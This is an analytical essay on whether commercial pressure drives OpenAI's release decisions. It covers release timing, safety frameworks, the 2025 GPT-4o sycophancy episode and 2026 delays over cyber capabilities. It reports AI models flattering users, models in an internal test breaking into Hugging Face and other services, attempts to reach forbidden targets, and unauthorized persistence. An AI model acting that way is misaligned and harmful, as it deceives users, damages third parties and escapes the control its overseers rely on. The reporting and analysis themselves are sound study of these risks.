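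The Critical rule was first tested in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the threshold for cyberattacks, and that it slowed development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. The largest planned run of that kind of training was still on hold. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

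On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, the most dangerous category the company recognises. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has since released it to the public with stronger safeguards, so the Critical threshold sets conditions on release rather than banning it.

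The Hugging Face break-in that summer also exposed a gap, because it came before any release that the High rule would have governed. OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that it was rewriting the document. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, but no new framework seems to have appeared by early December. It is also unclear who was running the existing one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded the responsible team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

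OpenAI has meanwhile moved towards Brundage's position on the burden of proof. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. The developer would then have to justify going ahead. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the rules. Altman and Brockman later proposed that all leading laboratories demonstrate adequate safeguards at agreed thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but they did not specify the thresholds.

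### Lightcap and OpenAI, point by point

| Point | Lightcap | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual or sudden release | Gradual, most fully in the joint interview with Altman | Gradual |
| Shape of progress | Gradual to staff, a "lurch forward" to everyone else | A continuous series of systems |
| Main teachers | Artists, developers, large customers | Real-world users, including those who misuse a model |
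| Main lessons | What people want and how their habits change | Threats, failures and better safeguards |
| Adaptation | Big organisations want to move fast but find it very hard | Society gets time to adapt |
| Grounds for holding back | Months of checks on GPT-4; no general rule | Risk thresholds, restricted access, pauses |

Lightcap's remark about lurching forward complicates OpenAI's argument. Society adapts to what it can see, so smooth progress in the laboratory does not help society adapt unless OpenAI also releases models often and in small steps.

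OpenAI says gradual release gives society time to adapt, but does not estimate how much time anyone needs. Lightcap's experience with customers gives some indication. If the large companies he described struggle to change even though they want the technology and pay for it, schools and courts will probably need longer. He did not draw that conclusion, which would support a slower pace than the one he was promoting.

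The feedback he described, such as the artists' comments on Sora, is also narrower than what OpenAI's safety case requires. Fraudsters have no reason to tell the company anything, and their victims may not know that AI was involved. OpenAI can learn about such fraud only by looking for misuse, which Lightcap did not discuss.

The biggest omission from Lightcap's account is any condition for stopping. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, four months before he and Altman spoke to 20VC, yet his known remarks do not mention it. According to Axios, Altman said in August 2026 that the company had always promised to act if abilities outran safety. Lightcap may well have agreed, but he does not seem to have said so in public.

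The official case also has an omission, since OpenAI's 2025 post explains iterative deployment without mentioning revenue. Its earlier post on misuse did note that safety research makes its systems more useful commercially. Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment is "primarily a business case". He agrees that the safety case supports it for now, but regards this as "essentially a coincidence".

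## Do commercial incentives set the pace of release?

Commercial pressure has influenced some of OpenAI's releases, most visibly in 2024 and 2025. In 2026, however, the company held back models it could have sold. OpenAI rarely explains its release dates, so most of the evidence comes from former staff, press reports and the company's own accounts of what went wrong.

### The critics' argument

The argument that commercial incentives set the pace of release is that a new model brings in subscribers and API customers, and a company that waits may lose them to a rival. Investors reward growth, which gives executives another reason to hurry. OpenAI also judges for itself whether a model is ready. Outside testers can advise it to delay a release, but they usually can't force it to.

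Under iterative deployment, a company learns something from a release whenever it happens, and learns it sooner by releasing sooner. "Learning from use" can therefore justify almost any release date, and it never gives the company a reason to wait. Without a firm rule for when to hold back a release, the people who want to launch will tend to win the close decisions, even if everyone acts in good faith.

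Former employees have made parts of this case from experience. Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing the company's priorities in general and did not point to a launch that OpenAI should have delayed.

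Steven Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020 to run its product safety work and later led the early stages of GPT-4's deployment. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he agreed that a company learns from releasing a system and can then improve it. But he thought there was "some bar at which it might not be responsible" to release one, however much the company would learn.

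Adler also said that rivals affected the rules he worked on. If another developer allowed a use of AI without a particular guardrail, that was "a meaningful consideration for us" in deciding whether to allow it too. Each company can reason that copying a rival adds little risk, and Adler feared a "race to the bottom". This is first-hand evidence that competition affected safety decisions at OpenAI, although it concerns permitted uses, not release dates.

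The complaint extends beyond OpenAI. Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI accepts much of this. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman defended commercial competition because it "drives progress, gives people choice" and helps prevent concentration of power. Yet they argued, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind. They want shared rules so that caution puts each company at less of a disadvantage. OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements and backed Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Such laws could weaken the objection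 that the company assesses its own work, but most of what it has asked for does not yet exist.

### Motive and effect

Proof that OpenAI was motivated by money would not show that a release was unsafe. A company may rush out a fix only to keep its subscribers, and the fix still protects them. It may also delay a launch for good reasons and learn nothing in the extra weeks. Judging motive requires knowing why a release date changed and who overruled whom, while judging effect requires knowing whether people came to more or less harm.

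If commercial incentives set the pace of release, we would expect OpenAI to move its release dates when rivals release, to be slow to correct harmful product behavior that its users enjoy, and to rarely accept a delay that costs it money.

### Rivals and release dates

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could talk as well as write, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to finish their tests in about a week, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful.

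The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, where it had once given them months. A person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months and found some dangerous abilities only after two. Some testers of o3, a model released that spring, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster.

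OpenAI's reply is reasonable for dangers the company already knows how to measure, because automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took people weeks. It is weaker for abilities nobody has thought to look for, since testers find those by trying things, and the GPT-4 example suggests that this can take months. The reports are good evidence that testing got shorter, but they don't show that a particular harm was missed as a result.

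OpenAI's clearest response to a rival came at the end of 2025. Google released Gemini 3 in November, and in early December Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI, telling employees that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". The company would postpone other work, including its advertising plans, to improve the chatbot. Lightcap defended the decision on stage in San Francisco on 9 December. Nolan reported that he described code reds as something many businesses do from time to time. "It's a way of forcing company focus," he said, and for a company "doing a bazillion things" he found it "quite refreshing". He said a big part of the aim was to make the models improve faster in certain areas.

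OpenAI postponed the advertisements, giving up some short-term income, to protect its position against Google and, among business customers, against Anthropic. Lightcap's defence makes sense from a management perspective, but he promised faster improvement without saying whether safety testing would speed up to match or whether users would get larger jumps between models.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days later. *The Verge* had reported that the company moved the release up from later in December because of competition, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason for releasing it that week. If *The Verge* was right, Google's launch moved the date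 by a couple of weeks at most. That would be evidence of a commercial motive, but no evidence has emerged that the earlier date made GPT-5.2 more dangerous.

Launch dates that fall close together are, on their own, very weak evidence that companies are reacting to each other. If three rivals each launched a notable model every two months, at random, about half of all days would fall within a week of a rival's launch. To show that a company moved its date in response to a rival, one needs to know the original date, as *The Verge* claimed to.

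Governments can also affect release dates. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer. Investors and executives told Axios that they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

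By late summer, OpenAI was slowing down while its main rival, Anthropic, pressed on. Axios reported that Anthropic said in August it had no need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. At the start of September, Anthropic released updated models that addressed customers' complaints about cost and excessive refusals, while OpenAI was restricting its new model's hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI therefore does not always match its rivals' release dates.

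### The model that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI later said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI explained the error in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week after the release. The company had added a reward signal to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of people using the old version, and the results looked good. *The New York Times* later reported that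 people who had the new version were more likely to come back every day.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so it weighed their impressions against favourable numbers and relied on the numbers. It has since called this the wrong decision.

Users began posting absurd examples of the flattery almost immediately. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over behaviour problems even when the ratings looked good.

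OpenAI corrected this quickly, and the lesson fed into later launches, as its theory of iterative deployment says it should. But its testers had already noticed something wrong before the release, and the usage signal gave the company a reason to overrule them. OpenAI might have learned the same lesson before the release by listening to them.

This was also not a very hard test of whether OpenAI will correct harms that users like, because the flattery had become a public embarrassment by the time the company acted. Retiring the older GPT-4o was harder because many people were attached to it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers within days after they protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, it said, only 0.1% of users were choosing it on a given day.

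*The New York Times* also reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "code orange". He told staff that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and the company set a goal of increasing daily use by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's record on this test is mixed, because it made and kept a safer product that people liked less, but was soon under pressure to win them back.

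### How users' choices train a model

The ratings in the GPT-4o case were a deliberate part of training. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains how users can also shape a model without anyone planning it. People discard the answers they dislike and post some of the others online or put them into their software. Developers then collect text from the web to train the next model, which learns disproportionately from answers that somebody thought worth keeping.

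This amounts to a hidden training objective. In REINFORCE, a standard method of training a model with rewards, each answer pushes on the model in proportion to its score:

average of [score × direction that makes the answer more likely]

Corrêa and colleagues prove that ordinary training on kept answers pushes a model in the same direction as scoring kept answers 1 and discarded answers 0, since answers that score 0 drop out of the average. Users who choose which answers to keep are therefore in effect setting the model's reward, though nobody has written that reward down or checked it.

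A small preference can build up this way. For example, a model might flatter in half its answers, and users might keep 60% of the flattering answers but only 40% of the frank ones. If each new model reproduces the mix that users kept, the share of flattery rises from 50% to 60% after one generation and to about 88% after five. Real developers filter their data and add safety training, which should slow or reverse this rise.

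The experiments used planning puzzles and involved no human users. The researchers gave Qwen3 4B, a small language model, 1,000 tasks in each of three domains: rearranging stacks of blocks, scheduling the work of Mars rovers, and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes through a maze. A computer program checked every plan. The researchers kept the shortest correct plan for each task, trained the model on these plans, and repeated the process. After five generations, the model solved almost three times as many block and Sokoban tasks as at the start, and about five times as many rover tasks. It also found longer plans. At first, most of its solutions to the block puzzles took 20 steps or fewer, but by the end many took 35.

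Selection can therefore change a model a great deal, even when the model learns only from its own output. But the program selected outputs for correctness, and people may choose them for charm instead. Corrêa and colleagues warn that a hidden reward could clash with safety training. That warning follows from their proof, but the puzzle experiments did not test it. The experiments also do not show that OpenAI's releases have made its models worse.

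People pay for a chatbot they enjoy using, so a company that trains on their approval is partly training on what sells. Commercial incentives can therefore affect what a model is like, regardless of when the company releases it. Altman's code red memo, sent seven months after the GPT-4o episode, called for "better use of user signals", according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

### Delays that cost something

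OpenAI had delayed a model for safety before 2026. *OpenAI Delays Open Model Release* reports that in July 2025 the company postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, for the second time that summer. OpenAI was going to give the model away, so it had little direct income to lose by waiting.

The delays of 2026 followed a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models that July. Fortune (2026) reported that the models in that internal test, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI has since deactivated, also hacked four other services. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

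OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, it was protecting outsiders better from its customers' use of AI than from its own. Critics who look only at release dates would miss the danger from internal use, although competition may also push a company to train and test its models too quickly.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirmed that month's reports about Astra, stating that the company was pausing any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported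 that customers would not pay for it.

The pause set OpenAI back by an unknown amount. Work on customer-facing products continued throughout. OpenAI restarted its largest suspended training run on 28 August and announced Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. It has not said how much revenue it lost, if any.

A later delay is stronger evidence. On 28 September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorized behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Altman was due to open the company's annual developer conference the next day, an ideal time to launch a model.

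OpenAI also had selfish reasons for caution by then. Technology executives were meeting President Trump that same day, under pressure over how people could abuse their models, and another break-in might have hurt the company far more than a late launch. The delay still shows that OpenAI can turn down an immediate commercial opportunity when its researchers object, which should seldom happen if the critics are right, but it doesn't prove that the company put safety above profit.

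There is also some evidence that the pause had an effect. OpenAI built a test from the Hugging Face incident that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for the earlier model. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and it credits several long-running research projects for Astra's better behaviour. The improvement is encouraging, but nobody can say how much of it came from the pause.

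Guidelight AI Standards, where Adler is now chief scientist, graded five laboratories on their published plans for containing a dangerous model. According to ZURB, OpenAI came first with three points out of five, mostly because it had paused work and described its steps. Adler was still surprised by how little the laboratories had said about handling a real escape.

OpenAI's leaders say the balance is changing. Altman wrote in August that he expected confidence in safety to "increasingly set the pace" of AI progress, as SmarterX reported, suggesting that it had not fully done so before. Brockman faced more direct questions in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), published the day after the Astra announcement. He and Thompson discussed OpenAI's commitment to alignment, meaning making AI behave as people intend, and debated whether the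 company had taken security seriously before the Hugging Face break-in. Brockman has a stake in the answer, so the delays are better evidence than his assurances.

### Whether to release at all

By November the dispute had moved from release dates to whether some models should ever reach the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees who understood what release would mean feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Their fear shows serious mistrust, but it is a prediction about what executives will do. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that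 the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

One proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and sell products built with them, such as products for science or business. This would stop outsiders from misusing the models directly. It would also end the public learning that iterative deployment depends on, and the companies would still have strong commercial reasons to keep building. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI, supports this objection.
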